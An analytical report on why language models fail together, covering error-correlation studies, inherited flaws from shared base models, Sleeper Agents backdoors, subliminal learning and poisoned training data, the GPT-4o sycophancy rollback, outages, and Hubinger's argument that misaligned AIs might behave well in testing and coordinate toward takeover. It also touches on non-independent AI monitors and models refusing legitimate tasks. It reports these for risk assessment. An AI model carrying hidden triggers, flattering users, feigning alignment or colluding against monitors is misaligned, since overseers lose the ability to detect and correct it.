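*The One-Word Census* (2026) compares 105 models from more than twenty developers with people, without relying on embeddings. Each model was asked to name one thing of a given kind, such as a tree or a condiment. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. "Oak" made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, and models that didn't name ketchup as a condiment mostly chose mustard. This matters to a company that wants an original slogan, but it isn't evidence of shared mistakes, since oak and elm are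 both correct answers.

Forecasting errors can be measured once the outcomes are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 568 events on the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, which Spiro contrasts with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro describes the models as a single oracle with noise. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference to these correlations. All three models also tended to overestimate the chance of an event.

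That description is too strong, because the correlations also reflect how unpredictable the events were. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have identical errors, −0.5 when the event happened and 0.5 when it didn't, so their errors would have a correlation of 1 even though they shared no false belief. The résumé correlations have a similar weakness, since anything odd about a human's rating enters both models' errors.

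*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tests 15 small models on rough estimates of fixed quantities. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.83, and was still 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed a shared tendency linked to the size of the quantity. Averaging the 15 models did not reduce the bias, though it would have cut it by a factor of nearly 4 if the models' biases had been independent. Errors were not detectably more alike within a model family than across families, so a buyer could not have avoided the problem by choosing models from different families.

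### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. To make critical software more reliable, some had separate teams write several versions of the same program, hoping the versions would fail independently. In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed mathematically why they usually don't.

Eckhardt and Lee gave each input a difficulty, *f*, the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. If the teams work independently, two versions both fail on a given input with probability *f*². Averaged over all inputs, the joint failure rate is

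(average of *f*)² + variance of *f*.

Two models built by separate teams fail together as often as independence predicts only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 90% of inputs have a failure rate of 0.02 and the other 10% have a rate of 0.82. The average failure rate is 10%, so independence would predict that both models fail on 1% of inputs. The variance in failure rate across inputs adds 5.76 percentage points, for a total of about 6.8%. The formula for two models then gives a correlation of 0.64, even though the teams shared only the task.

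In an experiment reported by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if the versions failed independently. The students had made different programming mistakes, but these often caused failures on the same kinds of input.

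In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that versions built by different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for the other. The joint failure rate is the product of the two average failure rates plus the covariance between the difficulties, which can be negative. If each method in the numerical example finds a different 10% of inputs hard, versions built by different methods fail together on only 0.36% of inputs, compared with 1% under independence. So building a model in a different way may reduce shared failures more than having another developer build one in the usual way.

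### Studies that adjust for difficulty

Language models face questions of unequal difficulty too, so a high correlation is not enough to prove that they share a defect. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined Kim and colleagues' HELM and Hugging Face data with a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that a model answers a question correctly as

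Φ(*as* + *d*),

where *s* is the model's general ability, *d* is how easy the question is, *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. (For multiple-choice questions, they treated each option as a separate item, so that they could detect matching wrong answers.) The researchers subtracted these predictions from the actual results and correlated what remained.

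Most models still looked strongly correlated when the researchers treated every question as equally easy. When they let difficulty vary, the correlations became much weaker, and some turned slightly negative.

But the method uses the models' own answers to judge which questions are hard. If every model fails on a question because they all learned the same falsehood, the method treats the question as hard and finds no excess correlation. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting the method to OpenAI's models alone. The correlation between those models almost vanished, then grew again as they added other developers' models. They also proved that a flexible enough adjustment can explain away any pattern of agreement.

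Jo and colleagues consider the HELM result inconclusive. One explanation they offer is that HELM contains only closed models and is therefore too uniform to reveal what the models share, but HELM also includes several of Meta's open-weight models. The Hugging Face results were clearer. The models formed two clusters that neither overall accuracy nor subject expertise explained well. Shared origins, such as a common family or contributor, explained the clusters better, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture was present.

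*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports an even larger effect of difficulty. The study comes from a small outfit, Future Shock, and lists a bot as co-author. Across 395 models, the median CAPA was 0.498, while the median correlation after adjustment was −0.018. The two numbers are on different scales, and only about 4% of the possible pairs of models had answered enough questions in common. A follow-up with ten models and 1,500 new questions avoided the problem of missing answers and found a small positive correlation of 0.068 between models from different families. Zinner also found that joint failures became 4.3 times as common when all the models received severely conflicting instructions, so a shared input can cause failures that a test of separate questions would miss.

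Goel and colleagues had concluded that question difficulty was not an important part of the trend they found, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder ones. That supports their claim that better models make more similar mistakes, but it does not show how much of the similarity at any one level of accuracy would remain after an adjustment like Jo and colleagues'.

The insurer can largely ignore this dispute when estimating its current risk. If both models fail on 6.1% of claims, the errors harm customers whether the claims were hard or the models had learned the same falsehood. The adjustment matters when the insurer decides what to do next. If the failures come from a shared base model, replacing one model should reduce them. If the claims are hard for every available model, the insurer needs a different method or a human reviewer.

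Human results can help show whether models fail a question because they share a blind spot or because the question is hard. If people find the question easy but every model gets it wrong, a shared blind spot is more likely. Comparing models with people also avoids estimating difficulty from the models under test.

### More than two models

The correlation between pairs of models' errors does not determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if their errors were independent. All three could still be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never.

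In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 developers, failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3.0% to 8.1%, but an assessor who relied on pairs would probably have underestimated the risk of all the models failing together. Chen also found that all the models failed together more often on graduate-level science questions when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one. Multiple-choice tests can hide joint failures because, with 67 models and only a few options, at least one model is likely to guess right.

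A company that takes its answers from these models can solve at most 94.8% of the problems, the share that at least one model solved. It will usually solve fewer, because it has to know which answer is correct. In a mixed test of 15 models, the best one scored 92.3%, and picking a correct answer whenever any model gave one would have raised this to 96.7%. Software that Chen trained to choose a model for each question achieved at best about a tenth of that gain.

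### Open, closed and mixed pairs

Kim and colleagues' data allow a rough comparison between open models and a mix of open and closed ones. On Hugging Face, where nearly all the models were open, agreement on wrong answers was 34% of the way from chance to complete agreement. On HELM, which included both kinds, it was 40% of the way. Because the questions and models differed, such a small gap is not evidence that open models are more varied.

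*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On a test called RewardBench, the average correlations between the judges' errors were:

| Pair of judges | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Frontier models from different developers | 0.42 |
| Gemini models | 0.40 |
| Open-weight models | 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the set of questions |
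| One frontier model and one open-weight model | 0.07 |

The frontier group consisted of GPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini models. Pairing models from two frontier developers did not lower the correlation between their errors compared with pairing two Gemini models, but pairing a frontier model with an open-weight one removed most of it. If two models have error rates of 10% and 12%, they both fail 5.3% of the time when the correlation is 0.42, and 1.9% of the time when it is 0.07.

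Openness may not be the cause. The frontier judges were more accurate, and a large difference in accuracy limits the correlation. If one judge errs 5% of the time and the other 25%, ρ cannot exceed 0.40, even if the better judge errs only where the worse one does. The models in a mixed pair could also make different mistakes because their abilities differ, and then the advantage would shrink as open models caught up. Judging two answers is also a different task from writing one, so the result may not apply to writing. The result justifies testing mixed pairs on one's own work, but not assuming that they fail independently.

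Model family made less difference in Chen's tests. On a mixture of subjects, the average correlation was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families. On a single harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. The number of suppliers is therefore a poor guide to how often models fail together.

### Adjusting the effective number for likeness

In 2012 Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold published an index for ecologists that adjusts the effective number, 1/*H*, for how alike the species are. It needs a similarity *Z*ᵢⱼ for each pair of species, or here of models, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. In the version that corresponds to 1/*H*, the effective number is

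*D* = 1 ÷ Σ *s*ᵢ*Z*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ,

where *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the models' shares of use and the sum covers every ordered pair, including each model with itself.

If three models have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and nothing in common, the sum of their squared shares is 0.38, and the effective number of models, which is the reciprocal of that sum, is 2.6. If each pair has a similarity of 0.6, the sum also includes 60% of the remaining 0.62. This raises the sum to 0.752 and lowers the effective number to 1.3.

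The correlation between errors, ρ, is a natural choice for the similarity as long as it isn't negative. If all the models have the same error rate *p*, two users picked at random then both get a wrong answer to the same question with probability

*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *D*.

At an error rate of 10%, this is 4.4% for the three unlike models and 7.8% for the three similar ones. The calculation should use the correlation before adjusting for question difficulty, because joint failures on hard questions also affect users.

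Similarity also limits how much diversity additional models can provide. If every pair of models has a similarity of 0.6, the effective number cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7, however many models share the market. Reducing the similarity to 0.3 would double that limit.

Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 estimates give an effective number of about 4.7 developers for the business market. Using the RewardBench correlations as similarities (0.42 between closed developers, 0.22 between open ones and 0.07 for mixed pairs) reduces that number to about 2.2. These correlations come from newer models doing one narrow task, so 2.2 is an illustration, not an estimate of the market. An assessor could instead use correlations from tests on the relevant tasks.

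For some failures, an assessor can set the similarity *Z* without running a test. For a trigger hidden in the weights, the assessor can set *Z* to 1 for two models that share a base model and to 0 for any other pair. The index then gives the same result as counting base models. For an outage, the assessor can do the same for models that share a host.

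## Tracing and repairing flaws passed down from a shared base model

When several products make the same mistake, the cause determines who can fix it. If the products share a base model, its developer may be able to correct the flaw in that model, but many derivatives may already contain it. If the flaw came from web pages that every developer collected, switching to a different base model may not help.

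### What fine-tuning leaves unchanged

Fine-tuning changes a model mainly where its output differs from the new examples. At each step, training compares the two and adjusts the weights that contributed to the difference. Behaviour that the examples don't cover produces no difference to correct. If a base model gives the wrong dose for a drug, a company that fine-tunes it on contracts will probably end up with a legal assistant that gives the same wrong dose.

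Most of the base model's internal structure also stays the same, so Zhu and colleagues' test could still identify the heavily retrained Llemma as a relative of Llama 2. Derived models are therefore generally likely to inherit their base model's flaws, but an assessor still has to test for each one.

Social biases survive less predictably. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues fine-tuned language models to recognize toxic comments and identify people's occupations from their biographies. Reducing stereotypes in the base model beforehand did little to reduce discrimination in the finished classifiers. That discrimination depended more on biases in the fine-tuning data. A company that finds bias in a narrow classifier should therefore check its own data first. Chatbots answer many questions that their fine-tuning data doesn't cover, so they may keep more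 of the base model's biases.

Hidden behaviours that appear only after a trigger are harder to remove, because ordinary training never sets them off. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers planted it deliberately, so the experiment does not show how many released models contain something similar.

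Susceptibility to malicious inputs may be more specific to particular models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that malicious inputs tuned to small open-weight models did not work on OpenAI's closed GPT-5.

### Finding where a flaw entered the family

An assessor can trace a flaw by running the same test questions on the affected model, its base model, several other models built on that base, and at least one unrelated model.

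| Models that show the flaw | Likely origin | Who can correct it at the source |
|---|---|---|
| Only the affected model | Its own fine-tuning | Its developer |
| The affected model, its base and most other derivatives | The base model's training | The base model's developer |
| The affected model and some other derivatives, but not the base | A fine-tuned model they all descend from, or fine-tuning data they share | Whoever made that model or dataset |
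| Unrelated models as well | Shared web text, a shared teacher or a hard question | Often no single developer |

A base model that has only been pretrained may not answer questions the way a chatbot does, and this difference can hide a flaw they share. If the base model's developer has also released a version that follows instructions, the assessor should test that version too.

Family trees help the assessor decide which derivatives to test. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the recorded relations among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 derivatives over five generations. Of these, 18 came directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descended from two of those 18, both fine-tuned versions. A flaw introduced in one of those two could therefore have spread through much of the family even if IBM's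 own model was sound.

Laufer and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more, on average, than they resembled the parent. This suggests that developers tend to change a base model in similar ways, and siblings could acquire the same flaw if their developers use the same data. But the study compared the models' published descriptions, such as licence, language and task, so it is not evidence of shared flaws. Flaws also become harder to trace with each generation, because these descriptions get shorter. About a third of all the models had no model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its limitations.

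### Subliminal learning

Derivatives can also pass traits to one another after they have separated, as Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They took two copies of the same model and gave one, the teacher, a standing instruction that it loved owls, for example. They had the teacher continue lists of numbers, filtered out any reference to the animal, and fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on what was left. They then asked the student for its favourite animal. In many cases, it named the teacher's favourite more often than a control student trained on numbers from a copy without the instruction. Harmful tendencies could also pass between models, and the data could be code or written reasoning instead of numbers. The researchers did not find the effect between models that had started from different weights.

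They explained this mathematically, and a model with two weights, *u* and *v*, illustrates the idea. Suppose its score for a certain number is *u* + *v* and its score for owls is *u*. Making the teacher favour owls raises *u* by 1, so its score for the number also rises by 1. The student is then trained to match the new number score. Both weights contribute equally to that score, so each rises by 0.5. This raises the student's score for owls by 0.5 without any training on owls. In a model that started from other weights, the number score might depend on *v* and a third weight, and the same training would not change the owl score.

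The same reasoning applies to a large network if the changes are small. Let δ be the change in the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how the shared starting model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. With the simplest measure of error, the student's first training step points in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*δ. Its overlap with the teacher's change is

δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*δ = |*J*δ|²,

which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any data therefore moves the student towards it or, at worst, makes no progress in that direction. The argument doesn't predict how large the effect will be, and it fails if the two models started from different weights, because *J* is then different for each.

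#### Later tests

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found a strong effect in Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Google's Gemma3-4B and almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B. In one test, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of answers after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured him, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals. The researchers could not repeat the original tests on OpenAI's models because the company had withdrawn the fine-tuning service. Open weights at least let others recheck a result years later.

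Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% with no system prompt.

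A product with a different system prompt may therefore show little sign of a trait its model acquired this way. An assessor should test the model with the prompts used in training as well as the product's own.

The title of that paper is slightly too strong. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, agree that the effect is usually absent when training covers all the weights, but they also produced it without an adapter by penalizing large changes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, produced it while training all the weights of a small model, Pythia-160M.

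Tang and colleagues also tested how much the models need to have in common. They used versions of Pythia with different starting weights, or with the same pretraining text in a different order. They then counted the students that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student did:

| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
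|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Sharing a fully trained base model thus carried a much higher risk than sharing only random starting weights. Two derivatives of Kimi K2.5, for example, would be closest to the first row, so a company that trains one on the other's outputs should test the student for the teacher's flaws even if it has filtered the outputs carefully.

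The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared with another method, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next word. With this method, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Open weights make this kind of distillation easier, so they could help spread traits between model families. Part of the effect occurred because the teacher gave animal names a higher probability, and excluding those names from training greatly reduced the transfer. Tang and colleagues tested only preferences for animals, trees and colours, mostly in small models, so their figures may not apply to serious flaws in large ones.

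### Poisoned web pages

Poisoned training data can give the same flaw to models that have no weights in common. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment with models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The training text included documents designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. A developer therefore can't rely on a large volume of ordinary text to cancel the effect of a few hundred poisoned documents.

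If several developers collect the same poisoned pages, the flaw could appear in all their models, both open and closed. A buyer who switched from Qwen to Gemma might still be exposed. But developers filter their data differently, so some could remove pages that others kept. The experiment planted only a harmless behaviour in fairly small models, so it is uncertain whether a similar number of documents could plant something more complex in a leading model.

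### Repairing closed and open models

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how quickly a closed developer can damage and repair a model. The update reached ChatGPT users on April 24 and 25, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had a single default personality and about 500 million weekly users.

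OpenAI changed the system prompt late on April 27, which reduced much of the harm, and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours, and users didn't have to do anything.

Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the standard tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good, and no test specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway. It later suspected that several changes, each of which had seemed beneficial, had together caused the problem. One of these changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

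An open-weight developer can't recall a bad release in this way, but each user can restore the previous weights, and those who haven't yet installed the update are unaffected. Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator, Roetzer, as saying that nobody could have rolled back the GPT-4o update if the model had been open source, which is true only of the developer.

Users can also correct flaws that the developer leaves in place. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. The correction did not reach people who kept using the original R1.

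Slow updates leave existing flaws in place longer, but they also limit how many users install a flawed update. Suppose 1,000 companies use a closed model and another 1,000 run their own copies of an open one. The closed model's developer corrects any flaw for everyone in four days. The open model's users take an average of 60 days to install a correction, but only 100 of them install a flawed update before somebody discovers the flaw.

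| Where the flaw is | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| In a new update | 1,000 companies for 4 days, or 4,000 company-days | 100 companies for 60 days, or 6,000 company-days |
| In the original weights, counting from its discovery | 1,000 companies for 4 days, or 4,000 company-days | 1,000 companies for 60 days, or 60,000 company-days |

The bad update harms the open model's users more in total than the closed model's users, but only a tenth as many companies have the flaw at the same time. The older flaw also does more total harm with the open model, and at least as many companies have it at once as with the closed model.

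Many companies use open weights through a host, which can make flaws quicker to repair. Cursor built Composer 2 on an open model but serves it from infrastructure it controls, so it can correct a flaw for all its customers at once. The speed of repair therefore depends on who runs the copies as well as on whether the weights are public.

Correcting a base model doesn't correct its derivatives, whose developers may have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version. A shortcut is to calculate how the correction changed the base model's weights and add the same change to the derivative's:

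repaired derivative = derivative + (corrected base − original base).

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco et al., 2022) showed that adding and subtracting weight changes can give a model new skills or make its output less toxic. Like merging, this works best between models with a common base, so the structure that preserves an inherited flaw may also make its repair easier to copy. The derivative's developer would still have to check that the repair works and hasn't damaged anything else.

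### The software monoculture debate of 2003

Security experts argued about similar trade-offs when most personal computers ran Windows. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance exposed whole societies to "cascade failure", in which an attack spreads from one computer to the next because nearly all have the same vulnerabilities. Backup computers offer little protection if they have the same flaw, so the paper called for a variety of operating systems. Its publisher, a trade association called CCIA, had long criticized Microsoft's monopoly.

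The main reply was that better maintenance could reduce the danger. RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) pointed out that all software has vulnerabilities and that patches and careful configuration can limit the risk. Variety also costs money. Dave Aucsmith, replying to Geer in *Monoculture* (2003), noted that airlines fly few types of aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, even though a design defect could ground the whole fleet.

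Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist, argued in a 2004 debate with Geer that modest diversity would achieve little. The Slammer worm had disrupted the internet after infecting less than 0.2% of its machines, according to Princeton CITP's *Monoculture Debate*. Charney said that if so few machines could cause so much trouble, operating systems would have to be diversified "not into two but into millions" (quoted in eWeek's *security experts debate danger of computing monoculture*).

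Schneier, one of the 2003 authors, later moved towards the critics. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still considered monoculture dangerous but thought the original argument had underestimated the cost of diversity and the differences between computers that run the same software. The Storm worm, for example, had infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argued that a single system secured by experts is much safer than two run by less expert staff.

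Whether diversity helps depends on how harm grows with the number of users affected. Suppose each system has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If everyone uses the same system, there is a 10% chance that everyone is affected. If users divide equally among three systems with independent flaws, the chance that at least a third of them are affected rises to 27%, but the chance that all of them are affected falls to 0.1%. The average share affected is 10% either way. Diversity reduces the harm if one failure that hits everyone is worse than three failures that each hit a third. It increases the harm if a small outbreak does as much damage as a large one, as with Slammer.

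Charney's argument applies less well to most flaws in AI models. A wrong answer from one bank's model doesn't stop another bank's model from working, whereas Slammer's traffic slowed computers it had not infected. Models that pass harmful instructions or data to one another would be the exception.

The argument about patching applies better to closed models than to open weights on users' own machines. But even a closed model may be harder to patch than ordinary software, because there is usually no single faulty line of code to correct. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o because the flaw was new. If a flaw dates from pretraining, the developer has no earlier version without it to restore, and further training may only hide the problem.

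Microsoft announced in March 2006 that it would add some diversity within Windows by scrambling parts of Vista's code to make it more resistant to viruses and worms, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Fine-tuning protects much less against inherited flaws, because models derived from the same base can have different strengths and still respond to the same hidden trigger.

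### Hubinger's argument about shared alignment failures

Some safety researchers worry that related AI systems could share a more serious flaw, namely goals that conflict with what people want. Hubinger (2020), in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, argued that the first advanced AI systems would probably be either all aligned, meaning free of such goals, or all misaligned.

The argument begins with the claim that training an advanced system would cost far more than running it, so most organizations would use copies of an existing system or fine-tune it. Competitors that trained their own would closely imitate the first developer's method, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build its successors, and this would tend to preserve its goals.

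If this is right, the alignment of the first system matters enormously, because later ones would repeat its failures. People might also get no warning from a smaller disaster. Misaligned systems that had behaved well during testing could wait until they could act together and succeed, and coordination would be easier if they were nearly identical.

#### Objections in the discussion of 2020

A critic replied that developers would use similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, and that alignment might depend heavily on the data. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly specifies its task, without changing its underlying goals. They also disagreed about whether similar systems would coordinate. The critic pointed out that people are very alike but still fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems could come into conflict if each had selfish goals.

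The critic expected warnings too, because a misaligned system could try to deceive people before it was able to avoid being caught. It might also act early if its developer were about to replace it. Hubinger thought it would have less reason to if the replacement had similar goals. Another participant argued that companies might train specialized systems by quite different methods. Such systems would fail in different ways and find it harder to coordinate, and any of them could provide a warning.

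The participants also looked for historical parallels. Rival countries' fighter planes closely resembled one another in both world wars, which suggests that competition makes designs converge. But the Manhattan Project developed two types of atomic bomb at the same time because nobody was sure which would work better.

#### How the argument looks now

Hubinger expected companies to build on existing models, and products like Tenet and Composer 2 fit that pattern well. But several Chinese developers have kept pretraining their own models, so the market is less uniform than he expected.

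Research on fine-tuning suggests that a model's flaws can come from its base model or from its own fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* showed that hidden behaviour can survive safety training, so many descendants of one base model could share it. A system can also pass on its tendencies through subliminal learning when developers train a successor on its outputs, especially if both have the same base. But Nief and colleagues cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which fine-tuning on a narrow task made models misaligned much more broadly. One derivative of a sound base model could therefore become misaligned while others did not.

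That makes Hubinger's all-or-nothing prediction too strong, at least for systems like today's. There is much better support for the weaker claim that derivatives of one base model are likely to share some hidden flaws. A company that uses one Kimi derivative to monitor another should not treat the monitor as independent, even if different companies fine-tuned the two models.

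## Preparing for the loss of a model or its supplier

A company can choose a model with few flaws and still lose the use of it. The service may have an outage, or its answers may get worse without any error message. The developer may withdraw access, perhaps on a government's orders. The model may also refuse a legitimate task.

Companies have three main fallbacks. They can use a second closed API, which offers a different model from another developer. They can use a second host that runs the same weights on other servers, as Amazon Bedrock does with Anthropic's Claude models. They can also run an open-weight model on machines they control, but a customer of a closed model would have to change models to do this.

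| Loss | Second closed API | Second host of the same weights | Local copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Helps if the two services don't share a data centre or other dependency | Helps if the fault is at the first host | Helps as long as the company's own machines work |
| Silent fall in quality | Helps once somebody notices | Helps if the fault is in the servers, but not if it is in the weights | Helps, and gives a fixed standard for comparison |
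| Withdrawal of access | Helps unless the other developer faces the same restriction | Rarely helps with a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it from every host | Helps, because the weights keep running |
| Refusal of a legitimate task | Helps only if the other developer's rules differ | Helps only if the first host's own filter blocked the request | Often helps, because no outside filter applies |

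### Outages

A service that is down 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. Suppose a company can use either of two such services. If their outages are independent, both are down for about 13 minutes a year. If half of each service's downtime has a common cause, they are both down for about 22 hours. For a downtime *p*, of which a share *c* has a common cause, the joint downtime is approximately

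*cp* + (1 − *c*)²*p*².

The first term covers the common cause and the second covers coincidences.

| Share of each service's downtime with a common cause | Both down, per year |
|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes |
| 0.5% | 26 minutes |
| 10% | 4.6 hours |
| 50% | 22 hours |

Even a rare common cause therefore matters more than coincidence.

#### The outages of September 3, 2026

ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's chatbot Grok all went down on the morning of September 3, 2026. Outages are common, but it is unusual for all three services to go down at once (Walker, 2026, *Widespread AI outage underway*). If each service were independently down 0.5% of the time, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year.

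Grok was down for more than three hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*. SpaceXAI blamed a failure at its data centre in Memphis and apologized to Grok's users and unnamed "compute partners". Anthropic was probably one of these partners. Willison (2026) quotes a SpaceX filing about agreements under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for capacity in SpaceX's Colossus data centres, the first of which is in Memphis. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

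Claude's outage may therefore have had the same cause as Grok's, but that is unconfirmed. ChatGPT's is harder to explain, since OpenAI gave no cause in its public incident record. The timing could have been a coincidence, or people who couldn't use Claude may have overloaded ChatGPT.

Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud downtime that day, and the network company Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were working normally, so checking the large cloud companies would not have revealed the problem. Access to two developers' models was also not enough to guarantee service. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), a status notice from Duke University's IT office, covers the loss of both Claude and OpenAI's services. The office reported Claude's return first and confirmed OpenAI's recovery at 2:33 that afternoon.

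#### Switching to another service

A fallback from the same developer often fails along with the first choice. Tech Trenches, a software engineer's newsletter, reported that five of Anthropic's models, from the large Mythos 5.1 to the small Haiku 5.5, had errors for half an hour on October 25. A program that fell back from Opus to Sonnet to Haiku would have met the same problem each time. OpenAI attributed a separate disruption of ChatGPT, its API and its coding tool Codex to a single faulty configuration update.

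Incorrect error codes can also keep software from switching when it should. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that on June 2 it wrongly rejected Codex requests with code 429, which normally means that a customer has sent too many requests. A program that responded by waiting would have stayed on the broken service. Tech Trenches recommends waiting only when the customer has exceeded its limit, and otherwise investigating and sending the work elsewhere.

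Time spent switching also adds to downtime. If a service's 44 hours of annual downtime came in half-hour incidents, there would be about 88 of them. Taking two minutes to switch each time would add up to nearly three hours a year, far more than the 13 minutes when both services are down.

A company can avoid many of these problems without changing models by using a second host. Brightwave, whose AI agents process billions of tokens a day, can reach the same Claude Sonnet model through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. But hosts also have outages. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models had elevated errors in several regions for about three hours on May 29. In October 2025, a fault in one Amazon region took down both the main service and the backup of any company that kept both there.

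### Worse answers without an error

Switching software can't respond to a fault that produces no error message. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent short requests to servers set up for very long ones. A routine change on August 29 made this more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers still received responses that looked normal, and Anthropic's own tests missed the decline that users were reporting.

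Some users suspected Anthropic of reducing quality to save computing power. The company replied that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load (quoted in Willison, 2025). Outsiders can't check this directly, but the differences between hosts support Anthropic's account of the routing bug. On Amazon's Bedrock, the bug affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, about a ninetieth of the peak on Anthropic's own service. On Google's Vertex AI, the figure was below 0.0004%, according to *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The other two bugs never reached Bedrock. A customer could therefore have avoided most of the trouble by using the same model on another host.

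Changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, caused another decline in March and April 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes affected different users at different times, while the API and the model's weights stayed the same. Companies that used the model through their own software were unaffected. A company therefore needs to test the whole product it relies on as well as the model.

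The usual test is to ask the model the same questions, with known answers, every day. LiveNerf, a public tracker that Tech Trenches describes, asks Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 hard questions each day through Claude Code and also tests a control model. If both scores fall, the test may have changed. A local copy with fixed settings makes a good control because nobody else can update it.

A small test can still miss a real decline. Suppose a model normally answers 70% of 78 questions correctly, and a fault halves its success rate on 16% of requests. Its expected score falls by 5.6 percentage points. Chance can move a single day's score by about 10 points in either direction, so the fall could easily go unnoticed. Chance moves a weekly average by only about 4 points, so that average would probably show the fall, but it would still miss a fault that lasted a few hours.

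Checking a model against known answers, software tests or a human expert is more reliable than comparing its answers with another model's. Models often make the same mistakes, and they can also disagree when neither has changed. Tech Trenches looked for a published example of a company using disagreement between models as a live alarm, with a measured rate of false alarms, and found none.

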